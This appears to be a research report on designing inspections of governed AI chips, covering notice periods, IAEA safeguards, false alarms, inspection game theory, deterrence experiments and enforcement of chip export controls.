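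### Notice, visas and other warnings

A random date is useful only if the owner learns of it too late to hide the evidence. If reinstalling approved firmware takes six hours, inspectors who give 24 hours' notice will find approved firmware. The same notice does little harm when they are looking for drilled packaging or cut circuits, which the owner cannot repair in a day. The notice period should therefore be shorter than the time the owner would need to hide the kind of tampering inspectors are looking for.

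Travel arrangements can also warn the owner. Inspectors may need visas, flights and permission to enter a secure building, and whoever handles each request learns that a visit is likely. Suppose the owner gets enough warning to hide its tampering before 40% of visits. To keep the chance of a visit the owner can't prepare for at 10% a month, the inspector must raise the monthly chance of a visit from 10% to 16.7%. If the owner always gets enough warning to hide its tampering, no visit rate is high enough.

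An agreement could require states to issue long-term, multiple-entry visas and data centres to clear a group of inspectors in advance. Inspectors could also live in the country. Another approach is to make the warnings uninformative. For example, a team might travel every month to a region with several data centres and learn only on the last morning which site it will visit, if any. Most of these trips would end without an inspection, so this makes sense only if travel costs are small compared with the risk of a leak.

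The IAEA proposes each inspector to the state and can send only those the state accepts, so the state knows who might arrive. It learns little about timing from this if the list is long and the inspectors travel often, but a state that accepted only a handful of inspectors could follow their movements to anticipate a visit.

At some plants that make nuclear fuel, the IAEA reduces what operators can do with a warning by having them send their operating data to an electronic "mailbox" in near real time. Inspectors then make random visits at short notice to check the data. An operator that learns of a visit can still move things around, but it cannot change what it has already declared. The owner of a data centre could likewise file a daily hash of its chips' logs. To hide a forbidden training run, it would have to produce false logs that matched the filed hashes, so it would need to have planned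 them before it knew about the visit.

### How the IAEA times its visits

The IAEA bases its inspection timing on the conversion time, its estimate of how quickly a state could turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. Its glossary defines this for a state that already has the necessary plants and has tested the process. The agency plans how often to inspect using the detection time, its estimate of how long it has to detect a step on the way to a bomb. Cochran gives the agency's target times, which applied in 2005 to states where it had not ruled out undeclared nuclear activities.

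| Material | Estimated conversion time | Target for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unused compounds of these materials | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Cochran thought the estimated conversion times for metal were realistic. In 1945, Los Alamos took nine days or less to make the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb. A one-month inspection target would therefore allow a state to finish the metal parts before inspectors arrive. Cochran also argued that even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to stop the work, and noted that limited resources and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the targets required.

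A chip agreement would need its own version of the conversion time, perhaps the time from tampering to a finished model. Unlike the nuclear figures, this would depend on how many chips the owner had. The gap between visits should also leave time to respond. If a training run takes 60 days and a government needs 20 days to confirm a finding and act on it, visits should be no more than 40 days apart.

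The IAEA has usually relied on regular visits, with surprise visits as an addition. Its standard agreement with states requires at least 24 hours' notice for routine inspections of plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. The agreement also lets the agency make some routine inspections without notice, as "a supplementary measure", on the principle of random sampling. Fishbone (1988), in *International Safeguards*, described making whole inspection visits at random as a promising new approach that still needed testing.

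The agency now uses short-notice random inspections at fuel fabrication plants, and it can use them elsewhere. At centrifuge plants that declare enrichment of 5% or less, inspectors have short-notice access to the centrifuge halls, under rules that protect the operator's technical secrets. AI companies would probably want similar protection for their models and data. If a state has accepted an additional protocol, which gives the agency wider access, inspectors already on the site can make some visits with as little as two hours' notice.

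The agency also works under quotas. Each year, a small site may have no more than one routine inspection, and a reactor no more than 50 person-days of inspection. One visible visit a year would be a very weak deterrent to tampering that left no trace. The limits matter less for nuclear material, because missing fuel is usually still missing at the next inspection. They would be a bad model for chips if owners could tamper by changing the firmware and then restore it. Special inspections can go beyond the quotas, but the agency must consult the state, which gives the state some warning.

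In 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, a little over two per site. The year before, its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field on a similar number of activities, or between four and five days each, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. Fishbone counted 2,133 inspections at 631 installations in 1987, with a safeguards budget of about $44 million. Seals and cameras cover much of the time between visits. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) lists nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals for 2025.

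Neither kind of timing helps if inspectors cannot get in. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran in June 2025, after Israeli and US attacks on nuclear sites there. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records a regular quarterly inspection at the Bushehr power station in early June 2026, but no access during the reporting period to any of Iran's other declared facilities. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reported later that month that the first aim of a return visit would be to check whether the agency's seals were intact and whether any material was missing. Seals can preserve evidence through a long interruption, but nobody can learn from them what has happened to the material until inspectors return.

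For chip owners, the cost of a visit depends mostly on how much computing has to stop. Suppose each chip earns $2 an hour. Taking 230 eight-chip servers out of use for a day would cost the owner about $88,000, while stopping a cluster of 100,000 chips for a day would cost $4.8 million. An owner can arrange for a scheduled inspection to coincide with maintenance, but a surprise visit may interrupt a training run. Inspectors making random visits should therefore examine a few servers at a time where they can, and leave work that requires a full shutdown for scheduled visits.

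## What do false alarms do to deterrence?

An owner who has never tampered can still fail an inspection. A seal may crack when a technician moves a server, a memory error may corrupt a log, or a chip may come back from repair with firmware not yet on the inspector's list. A false alarm occurs when the inspector concludes from such a failure that the owner has tampered.

False alarms weaken deterrence because they make complying less attractive. Let α be the false alarm probability, the chance that the inspector accuses an owner who has complied, over the same period as the detection probability p. Let E be what a false accusation costs the owner in legal fees, idle chips and lost customers. Complying is then worth −αE on average instead of zero, while tampering is still worth (1 − p)G − pL. Tampering stops paying when

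p ≥ (G + αE)/(G + L).

In the running example, a 5% chance of a false accusation that costs 200 raises the threshold from 10% to 11%. If the authorities punish an innocent owner as heavily as a guilty one, that cost rises to 900 and the threshold rises to 14.5%.

The increase is modest as long as the inspector accuses guilty owners far more often than innocent ones. If the inspector accused both equally often (p = α) and the penalty were the same for everyone, no amount of inspection would make complying better than tampering.

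Avenhaus derives the same threshold using a model in which inspections are free but a false alarm hurts both the owner and the inspector. If the owner always complied, the inspector could only lose by inspecting and would stop, so some tampering remains in equilibrium. Suppose each inspection has a 90% chance of catching tampering and a 5% chance of a false alarm that harms the inspector by 20. With the harms assumed earlier (500 from undetected tampering and 100 from detected tampering), the owner tampers 0.28% of the time, about the same as when inspections never erred but cost 1 each. Commitment solves this problem too. If the inspector credibly announces a false alarm probability, which determines how readily it will raise an alarm, it can choose one at which the owner complies.

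An inspectorate could also lower E by compensating owners for mistaken accusations. But if the compensation exceeded what an accusation cost them, they would have a reason to provoke false alarms.

### How false flags add up

An inspector whose checks are individually reliable may still accuse honest owners often. Suppose a check wrongly flags an unaltered chip 0.5% of the time, and the inspector checks 230 chips, enough for a 90% chance of selecting at least one of 1,000 tampered chips among 100,000. The chance of at least one false flag is

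1 − 0.995^230 ≈ 68%.

To bring this down to 5%, the inspector would need a check that wrongly flags only about one unaltered chip in 4,500.

An honest owner's chance of facing at least one false alarm grows with each inspection. If each monthly inspection has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. Avenhaus and Okada (1992) calculate the overall probability in the same way in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*.

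The inspector can reduce false alarms by waiting for several flags before accusing anyone, but will then miss more tampering. The table assumes that a check always flags a tampered chip and that false flags occur independently.

| Flags needed for an alarm | Chance of accusing an honest owner | Chance of an alarm if 1,000 chips are altered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 97% |
| 2 | 32% | 86% |
| 3 | 11% | 67% |
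| 4 | 3% | 45% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 13% |

In the running example, even the 13% chance of an alarm in the last row is enough to deter an owner from tampering with 1,000 chips, because it is above the threshold. An inspector who waited for six flags would accuse an honest owner only about once in 800 inspections, but smaller violations could then be mistaken for honest errors. An owner who tampered with 500 chips for half the gain would face a 3% chance of an alarm and expect to make more than $20 million. If the inspector acted on four flags, the chance would be 20% and the tampering would not pay.

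False flags may also share a cause. A faulty firmware update could raise flags on 50 chips at once, which would set off an alarm under every rule in the table. The inspector should check whether the flags have a common source before counting them separately.

### How much does one alarm prove?

Suppose 1% of owners tamper, and an inspection catches 90% of those who tamper but raises a false alarm for 5% of those who don't. If 1,000 owners are inspected, nine of the ten who tampered set off an alarm, and so do about 50 of the 990 honest owners. Only nine of roughly 59 alarms, or about 15%, are real.

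Successful deterrence further lowers the chance that an alarm is real. If only 0.25% of owners tamper, that chance drops to 4%. Governments may stop acting on alarms after repeated false ones, which raises the detection probability needed for deterrence.

If 1% of owners tamper, the false alarm probability would have to be about 0.1% for 90% of alarms to come from violations.

### Testing data that the owner can falsify

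The inspector must choose between two hypotheses, that the owner complied or that it tampered, and can err by raising a false alarm or by missing a violation. In most uses of statistics, nobody manipulates the data to mislead the tester, but an owner who tampers can, and will do so in whatever way is least likely to cause an alarm. Avenhaus and colleagues therefore treat inspection as an extension of hypothesis testing in which one player can manipulate the evidence.

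The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best test when the form of tampering is known. Suppose an inspection has four possible results, with these invented probabilities.

| Finding | If the owner complied | If the owner tampered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken seal and log error | 1% | 30% | 30 |
| Broken seal only | 3% | 24% | 8 |
| Log error only | 4% | 16% | 4 |
| Neither | 92% | 30% | 0.3 |

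The inspector wants to catch as much tampering as possible while accusing no more than 4% of honest owners. Each finding it treats as an alarm raises both the detection probability and the share of honest owners accused. It should start with the finding that has the highest ratio of detection to false alarms and work down in order of that ratio until it reaches the 4% limit. That means raising an alarm whenever the seal is broken, which catches 54% of tampering. Raising an alarm only for a log error with an intact seal would also accuse 4% of honest owners, but would catch just 16% of tampering. No other rule within the limit catches more than 54%, because replacing a finding with one that has a lower ratio gives less detection for the same number of false alarms.

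The owner's gain and loss affect only how many false alarms the inspector should accept, not this calculation. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, use this fact to split the game into two simpler ones. In the first, the false alarm probability is fixed and the violator has already decided to cheat. The inspector chooses the test that maximizes the detection probability, and the violator chooses the way of cheating that minimizes it. This game is zero-sum because both sides care only about whether there is an alarm. The second game uses the payoffs to determine the false alarm probability and how often the inspected party cheats. In equilibrium, the detection probability equals the threshold (G + αE)/(G + L).

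Avenhaus and Zamir apply this to nuclear accounting. At the end of each period, inspectors compare the amount of material they measure in a plant with the amount that should be there. Measurement errors make some difference normal, and a violator can spread a theft over several periods so that each difference looks ordinary. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best test is to add up the differences from all periods and raise an alarm when the total is too large. A chip inspector might similarly compare a data centre's electricity use with the amount its declared computing should have needed.

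Suppose the typical error in each quarter is 1 unit, the errors are independent, and an owner hides 4 units of computing over the year. The inspector accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm for the whole year. If it tests each quarter separately, it has a 37% chance of catching an owner who spreads the hidden computing evenly. If it tests the annual total, the chance is 64%, however the owner spreads the hidden computing. The inspector could demand much stronger evidence and still deter the owner in the running example. Even with only a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, a test on the annual total would have about a 10% chance of catching the owner.

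The problem can be split into two games only if the timing of detection does not matter and the violator cannot change its plan midway. When Avenhaus and Zamir dropped these assumptions, they had to calculate the equilibrium numerically because the equations became too complex to solve exactly. Timing does matter for chips, because an annual total comes too late to stop a training run that lasts a few weeks.

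### Is catching a cheater once enough?

Shavit's inspection scheme assumes a "covert adversary", who cheats only if it can still appear compliant. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why this assumption makes an inspector's job much easier. A covert adversary has to stay hidden every time it cheats, so it can't attack the safeguards as freely as one that does not mind exposure. The inspector has to catch only one instance of cheating, so it can combine several imperfect methods and check random samples.

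Cankaya also sets out the main objection. When a log fails to match its fingerprint, the cause may be cheating, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, or an error in how the checking software handled an unusual case. If the owner knows it can blame a malfunction, it has less reason to fear getting caught. But if the inspector treats every fault as deliberate, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

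The objection can greatly raise the detection probability needed for deterrence. If an owner in the running example can explain away three out of four real catches and keep its gain, the inspector needs a 40% chance of detection instead of 10%.

The objection is stronger for a log error, which has many innocent causes, than for a hole drilled through a chip's packaging, for which it is hard to think of one. Excuses also become less convincing with repetition. At 230 checks a month and a false flag rate of 0.5%, an honest owner would have about 14 flags a year, while an owner with 1% of its chips altered would have about 41. Random faults would almost never produce that many, so a long-running violation would be difficult to pass off as bad luck. A violation that lasted one month or involved only a few chips would be much easier to excuse.

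One catch is therefore enough only if the inspector can find out what caused it. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical. The two sides would also agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations, which must end by attributing the problem to error or malice. Cankaya leaves it to other experts to decide what those investigations should consist of.

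### A quick check, then a closer one

The usual way to reduce false alarms is to check flagged items again. Suppose the inspector makes the same 230 quick checks, then examines every flagged chip more closely. The closer examination detects 95% of tampered chips and misclassifies 0.1% of unaltered ones as tampered.

For an honest owner, only about one chip per inspection needs the second examination, which cuts the chance of a false accusation from 68% to 0.1%. An owner who has altered 1,000 of its 100,000 chips still has an 89% chance of being caught. If 1% of owners tamper on that scale, about 90% of accusations are correct, compared with 1.4% if inspectors relied on the quick checks alone.

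These figures hold only if the quick check and the closer examination make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the same faulty list of approved firmware, the closer examination will repeat the quick check's error. The inspector also has to secure a flagged chip immediately, or the owner could replace it before the closer examination. Because the closer examination cannot catch tampering that the quick check missed, the quick check should err on the side of flagging too many chips.

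The IAEA worked this way in 1983. It used its goal of a false alarm probability below 5% only to set sample sizes. The actual rate was far lower, because inspectors followed up each anomaly to rule out innocent explanations. They found many anomalies every year, mostly minor, and the agency reported that it had resolved them all. The usual causes were printing errors, problems of interpretation, measurement errors and instrument failures. This record suggests that follow-up can prevent false accusations across a large programme (almost 1,700 inspections in 1982). It is weaker evidence that follow-up would expose a violator, because an agency that accepted excuses too readily could have had the same record.

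The IAEA could also act against a state that obstructed an investigation to avoid a finding. Its director general had to tell the agency's board if inspectors could not verify that a state had diverted nothing, for example because the state restricted their access or could not adequately explain missing material. The board could then impose sanctions without proof of diversion. By 1983, the agency had reported two such cases, and both were later resolved. A chip agreement could likewise penalise an owner for refusing to hand over a flagged chip, whatever the reason for the flag.

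If follow-up is reliable and cheap, false alarms may have little effect on how an inspector plans its visits. Avenhaus and Krieger (2011), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, model two surprise visits a year to a nuclear plant, where inspectors can resolve any false alarm at a fixed cost. Suppose the visits always detect tampering, and a full year of tampering is worth 100 to the operator. A penalty of 33 is enough to deter it if there are no false alarms, but the penalty has to be 43 if each visit has a 5% chance of a false alarm that costs the operator 200. Avenhaus and Krieger expect the real cost of false alarms to be very small compared with the other terms in the model, and conclude that planners can ignore them. Inspectors of AI chips cannot assume this until they have a follow-up procedure that reliably tells a malfunction from tampering.

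## Do people and firms respond to inspection as the theory predicts?

The calculations so far assume that owners and inspectors work out the odds and act on them. Researchers have tested versions of this assumption on laboratory volunteers, Danish taxpayers and Indian factories.

### Heavier punishment in the laboratory

*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) tested the paradox of penalties on 196 people. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker 2009) gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

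Participants at the University of Leipzig first earned money in a quiz. A computer then made half of them potential thieves and the other half inspectors for 30 rounds. Each round put them in new anonymous groups of four: two people who could steal from each other, and one inspector for each of them. A theft earned the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspector paid 5 points to check and received 10 for catching a theft. The punishment was 6 points in 15 of the rounds and 25 points in the other 15, so thieves who were caught ended up 1 point or 20 points worse off than if they had not stolen.

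The deterrence threshold is therefore 5/6, or 83%, under the light punishment and 5/25, or 20%, under the heavy one. In equilibrium, inspectors check at these rates, and people steal half the time under both punishments, because at that rate inspectors do equally well whether or not they check. The table compares these predictions with the range of rates in the middle half of the rounds.

| | Equilibrium | Light punishment came first | Heavy punishment came first |
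|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection, light punishment | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, heavy punishment | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |
| Theft, light punishment | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, heavy punishment | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |

Inspectors checked less when the punishment was heavy, but the drop was much smaller than the equilibrium prediction. Theft fell by about 20 percentage points, although the theory predicts no change. So the strict form of the paradox did not hold, and raising the penalty deterred theft better than Tsebelis's argument implies.

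The results suggest that owners may not comply as soon as detection passes the threshold. Under the heavy punishment, inspectors checked between one and a half and nearly three times as often as the threshold requires. At an inspection rate of 36%, a theft lost the thief 4 points on average, yet people still stole in a third to a half of their decisions. Under the light punishment, theft was profitable on average, but more than a third of decisions were still honest.

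Rauhut and Junker tried to reproduce this pattern with simulated players whose choices were partly random. The simulation fit best when chance and calculation had about equal weight in each decision. Simulated players who misjudged the odds but otherwise chose perfectly did not behave like the real ones. They conclude that heavier punishment deters people only because people are imperfect strategists, but acknowledge that this result depends on the kind of randomness they assumed. Honesty alone is still a poor explanation, because it could explain why some people turned down a profitable theft but not why others committed an unprofitable one.

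Rauhut also found that people learn slowly in inspection games. Participants had only 15 rounds to get used to each punishment, and a chip owner facing a monthly draw would need more than a year to gather as much experience. Even with more time, learning may not lead to the equilibrium. In the inspection game between AI systems that Agarwal and colleagues studied, gradual learning does not generally converge to it.

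The experiment provides little evidence about inspector leadership, because inspectors chose freely in every round and could not commit to an inspection rate. The stakes were also small, since potential thieves started with about €22 on average. Nobody could build a reputation, because partners changed every round.

### Fines and bonuses

A regulator could reward owners who comply as well as punish those who don't. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared the two methods in another laboratory inspection game. Standard theory predicts that fines reduce violations but that bonuses for compliance increase them.

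The second prediction makes sense if the inspector must pay the bonus. In the running example, an inspection costs 1 and the owner tampers 0.25% of the time. Suppose the inspector must also pay 1 to every owner it checks and finds compliant. Checking a compliant owner now costs 2, so the inspector will keep checking only if the owner tampers about twice as often. Fines have the opposite effect if the inspector keeps them. A fine of 400 would double what the inspector gains by catching a violation and halve the tampering rate.

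In the experiment, fines deterred violations, but bonuses had a much weaker effect than the theory predicts. Fines therefore worked in both laboratory games, although in equilibrium they should have worked only in this one. A chip regulator that offered faster licence renewals to owners with clean inspections would probably not cause a large increase in tampering, but the experiment gives no strong reason to expect much extra compliance either. Paying for the rewards from a separate budget would remove the theoretical problem, because the inspector would no longer lose anything by finding an owner compliant.

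### Taxpayers whose income someone else reports

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, ran a field experiment in the Danish tax system with a representative sample of more than 40,000 people. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. According to *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) in the United States, the authority then randomly divided people from both halves again and told them in advance that the chance of their next return being audited was zero, 50% or 100%.

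As the theory predicts, people who had been audited declared more of their self-reported income the following year, and so did people who were threatened with an audit. This supports the idea that an owner's belief about detection affects compliance, and that both experience and an announcement can change that belief. But the threatened chances of an audit were far higher than a chip inspector is likely to need. A response to a 50% chance of an audit does not show how people would respond if the chance rose from 5% to 15%.

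The audits found a much larger difference between kinds of income. People evaded tax on between 0.2% and 0.9% of the income that an employer, bank or other third party also reported to the authority, and on roughly 37% of the income that only they reported. Self-reported income was about 5% of the total but accounted for 87% of detected evasion. NBER attributes Denmark's low overall evasion more to third-party reporting than to any moral reluctance to cheat.

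This comparison is weaker evidence than the audit experiment, because nobody assigned kinds of income at random. People who want to evade tax may choose work that leaves no second record. But the gap is so large that self-selection would have to be extreme to explain all of it.

An owner's declaration of what its governed chips computed resembles self-reported income. A chipmaker's sales register, an electricity supplier's bills or a log that the owner cannot edit would provide a second record to check it against. An inspector who can compare the declaration with one of these may deter more tampering than one who makes extra visits to read the owner's files. The second record has to come from a source the owner doesn't control, which rules out a subsidiary that rents the owner its data centre.

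The Danish audits also cleared many people who might have looked suspicious. Many taxpayers reported incomes right at the point where the marginal tax rate jumped from 49% to 62%, but auditors found that the vast majority of them had not evaded tax. They had presumably worked less or lawfully reduced their taxable income. A limit on training runs could likewise produce many runs just below it, and most of them might comply.

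### Certainty and severity

The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. Becker had noticed the same tendency in American crime statistics. On this view, a regulator should spend money on finding tampering before it asks for larger fines.

The evidence on whether more severe punishment deters crime is mixed. Rauhut and Junker cite a 2003 overview by Doob and Webster, whose title recommends accepting that longer sentences have no effect on crime. They also list field studies that did find an effect of punishment, including work by Nagin in 1998.

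The paradox of penalties makes field data hard to interpret. If the police patrol less after a legislature doubles a penalty, someone who looked only at penalties and crime rates could wrongly conclude that severity does not matter. In the Leipzig experiment, which also recorded the inspectors' choices, heavier punishment clearly reduced theft.

The threshold formula also allows for both results. Raising penalties has diminishing returns, so severity would seem unimportant in a study of offenders who already faced heavy sentences.

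This research is also hard to apply to firms because the penalties differ in timing. A longer prison sentence adds years that an offender would serve far in the future and may hardly consider, while cutting off a firm's chip supply would hurt it within months. A severe penalty that arrives quickly could therefore deter a firm even if longer sentences do little to deter burglars.

### Random visits or the inspector's judgement?

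A test in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that more inspection can achieve surprisingly little. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the inspection rate at randomly chosen industrial plants. J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials, describes the design in a project summary of the same name. Of 960 heavily polluting plants, 481 received at least one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. The other 479 plants served as the comparison group.

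The treatment plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards, according to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014), the working paper that preceded the article. But compliance rose only marginally, and average emissions did not fall significantly. The extra inspections uncovered no additional extreme polluters (plants emitting at least five times the limit) and led to no additional costly penalties.

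Part of the explanation is that the regulator largely kept its expensive sanctions for extreme polluters, so an ordinary violator could expect a citation and little else. The detection probability p in the threshold rose, but the probability q that a finding leads to a sanction stayed low.

Duflo and colleagues emphasise a second explanation, that random visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it visited half of them less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In simulations based on the experiment, visits assigned by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. This comparison had to be simulated because the trial changed both the number of inspections and the way plants were chosen. The regulator had this advantage even though Duflo and colleagues found that it knew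 little about how much individual plants polluted. They also found that better monitoring would have reduced emissions.

Work on American factories and other workplaces also favours targeting. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* found that randomly assigned government safety inspections reduced serious injuries and illnesses by 9% over the next five years, so random inspections were useful there, unlike in Gujarat. But in simulations, sending inspectors where a machine-learning method estimated they would help most averted 66% more injuries at the inspected workplaces, at no extra cost.

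These results seriously challenge the case for purely random inspection, but they apply only partly to chips. A factory with old equipment that polluted last month is likely to pollute next month, and few employers cause injuries deliberately. A chip owner, by contrast, can work out how the inspector chooses targets before deciding whether to tamper. If a clean record leads to fewer visits, an owner who plans to tamper can build one first.

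An inspector can use its judgement about where to go and still keep every site at risk of a visit. Suppose it can visit 15 of 100 sites each month, each site has a different owner, and ten sites look suspicious. If it uses all 15 visits on those ten, the owners of the other 90 can tamper freely. If it instead visits ten of the 100 sites at random and uses the other five visits on randomly chosen suspicious sites, every owner faces at least a 10% chance of a visit, which is the threshold in the running example. A suspicious site faces a 55% chance if the two draws are independent.

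The random visits also show whether the inspector's suspicions are accurate. If the inspector finds as much tampering on random visits to the 90 ordinary sites as at the ten suspicious ones, it should change how it picks targets. An inspector that visited only suspicious sites would find tampering only there, and might take this as proof that its judgement was sound.

### Who checks the auditors?

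Another experiment in Gujarat studied inspectors who had reasons not to report what they saw. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to choose and pay private auditors, who visited three times a year and sent their readings to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) write in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that a plant could reportedly buy an audit for $200–300, often less than taking the readings would have cost.

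Under the system's formal safeguards, auditors could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the regulator barely used the reports because it did not trust them. Industry even asked the state's high court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed them up.

According to 3ie, which helped fund the study, the experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, and 233 of them entered a new four-part system.

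1. Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers and regulator had assigned to it at random.
2. Auditors received a flat fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the percentage but not when the agency would come.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the agency's.

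Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant met the standard, and many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new one, false reports of compliance were 80% less common. The same auditors reported more truthfully at plants under the new system than at those under the old one, so the change did not come simply from using more honest auditors. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants reduced theirs the most. Duflo and colleagues consider this unsurprising, since the dirtiest plants faced the harshest penalties.

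The researchers introduced all four parts together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They have some non-randomized evidence that the second-year bonuses helped. The back-checks were probably more powerful than the 20% rate suggests. If each reading had an independent 20% chance of being repeated, an auditor who invented ten readings had an 89% chance that the agency would repeat at least one of them.

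In Bova et al.'s simulations, paying every auditor and penalising missed violations worked better than paying them for the violations they caught. Gujarat's system was much the same, since auditors earned their fee whatever they found and gained nothing by inventing violations. The regulator later issued new guidelines that drew on the project's findings, according to *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?* from the International Growth Centre, another of the project's funders.

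Many of the readings just below the limit in Gujarat were false, but most Danish taxpayers near the threshold were honest. A chip inspector who sees a cluster of training runs just under the permitted size therefore cannot tell from the pattern alone whether owners are adapting to the rule or lying about the size of their runs. The inspector could find out by repeating some of the measurements.

### A few large firms with good advisers

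None of these experiments involved companies that own hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Such companies employ lawyers, security specialists and financial analysts, who can study the inspection rules for months before anyone decides to tamper, so they should make fewer careless choices than the volunteers in Leipzig. Their behaviour should therefore be closer to what the threshold formula predicts, and an inspection rate comfortably above the threshold should deter them more reliably than it did the volunteers.

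Better advice could also bring back the paradox of penalties. If heavier punishment worked in the laboratory because people were poor strategists, it may work less well when the firm and the inspectorate are both sophisticated and the inspectorate is free to save money by inspecting less. Commitment to an inspection rate would then matter more for chips than the laboratory results suggest. But large organisations also make mistakes. A manager whose career depends on finishing a model may take a risk that shareholders would reject, so the relevant gain and loss may be the manager's rather than the firm's.

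Averages are also less informative when there are few firms. A tax authority's letter can succeed by persuading most recipients to declare more income. But if ten firms own most of the governed chips and each independently complies with 95% probability, the chance that all ten comply is only about 60%. A rule meant to stop every large violation needs much stronger evidence than a rule meant to reduce total tax evasion or pollution.

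The Danish finding about second records probably applies best to AI chips, because it depends less on how people make decisions under risk. An independent record makes a false declaration easier to expose whether the owner is careless or calculating. The main risk is that a very large firm may influence whoever keeps the record. For example, a chipmaker may hesitate to report a customer that accounts for a tenth of its sales.

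The same concern applies to auditors. A Gujarat audit team could work for up to 15 plants a year, so no single plant had to be its main source of income. An auditor of AI companies might have only two or three clients, and would have more to lose by offending one. Central payment would help, but random assignment would help less if few auditors were qualified, because each would soon be assigned the same clients again. The back-checks would also require a second group of experts able to examine the same chips.

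The weak response of Gujarat's factories to extra inspections may be the most relevant warning. Large AI companies could be harder to punish than factories, because a government may depend on them for tax revenue, military software or its lead over a rival. If the last company that inspectors caught received only a citation, a firm with good advisers would notice, and doubling the number of visits would probably change very little.

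## What does the enforcement of chip export rules show about firms?

The enforcement of US export controls is the nearest real counterpart to inspections of governed AI chips. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the licences and investigates violations.

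Chip export rules mostly concern where chips go and who receives them, not whether anyone has altered their safeguards. A smuggled chip may work exactly as its maker intended, so export cases are poor evidence of how easily inspectors could find tampering. They are better evidence of how firms, and the people inside them, behave when breaking a rule is very profitable and punishment is slow and uncertain.

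### How many chips get through?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 accelerators into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. An earlier estimate by CNAS (2025), which covered only 2024, had a median of about 140,000 chips and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

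Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate how many chips were smuggled. The first adds up the chips in public allegations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for allegations that may be false and for smuggling that never became public. This gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by their likely sales, which gives 700,000. The two methods share some cases, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

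BIS, which has to stop this trade, has fairly little money for the job and relies on old technology, according to Avellar and Grunewald (2026) in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. For the 2027 fiscal year, the Trump administration wants to give the agency $450 million, which Avellar and Grunewald think would not fully close the gap. In the largest case so far, prosecutors allege a scheme involving $2.5 billion worth of servers, more than five times the requested budget.

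### When does smuggling pay?

Suppose a smuggler buys chips for a price V and makes a profit of mV by reselling them in China. By the time anyone looks for the chips, the smuggler has the money and keeps it. If the authorities find out, there is a probability q that they impose a fine of f times the purchase price. By the earlier formula for a violator who keeps the whole gain, smuggling stops paying when

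p ≥ m/(qf).

Here p is the chance that the authorities ever discover the scheme, whether through an inspection, an informant or a bank record.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 caps the civil fine at twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum of a few hundred thousand dollars, whichever is larger, so f is at most 2 for large deals. Epoch AI lists one case in which chips bought for about $50 million sold for $103 million, and another in which chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million. Those are margins of 106% and 28%, before the costs of shipping and middlemen. With the maximum fine, the required detection probabilities are as follows.

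| Smuggler's margin | Every finding leads to the fine | Half do | A quarter do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 100% | 50% | 100% | Impossible |

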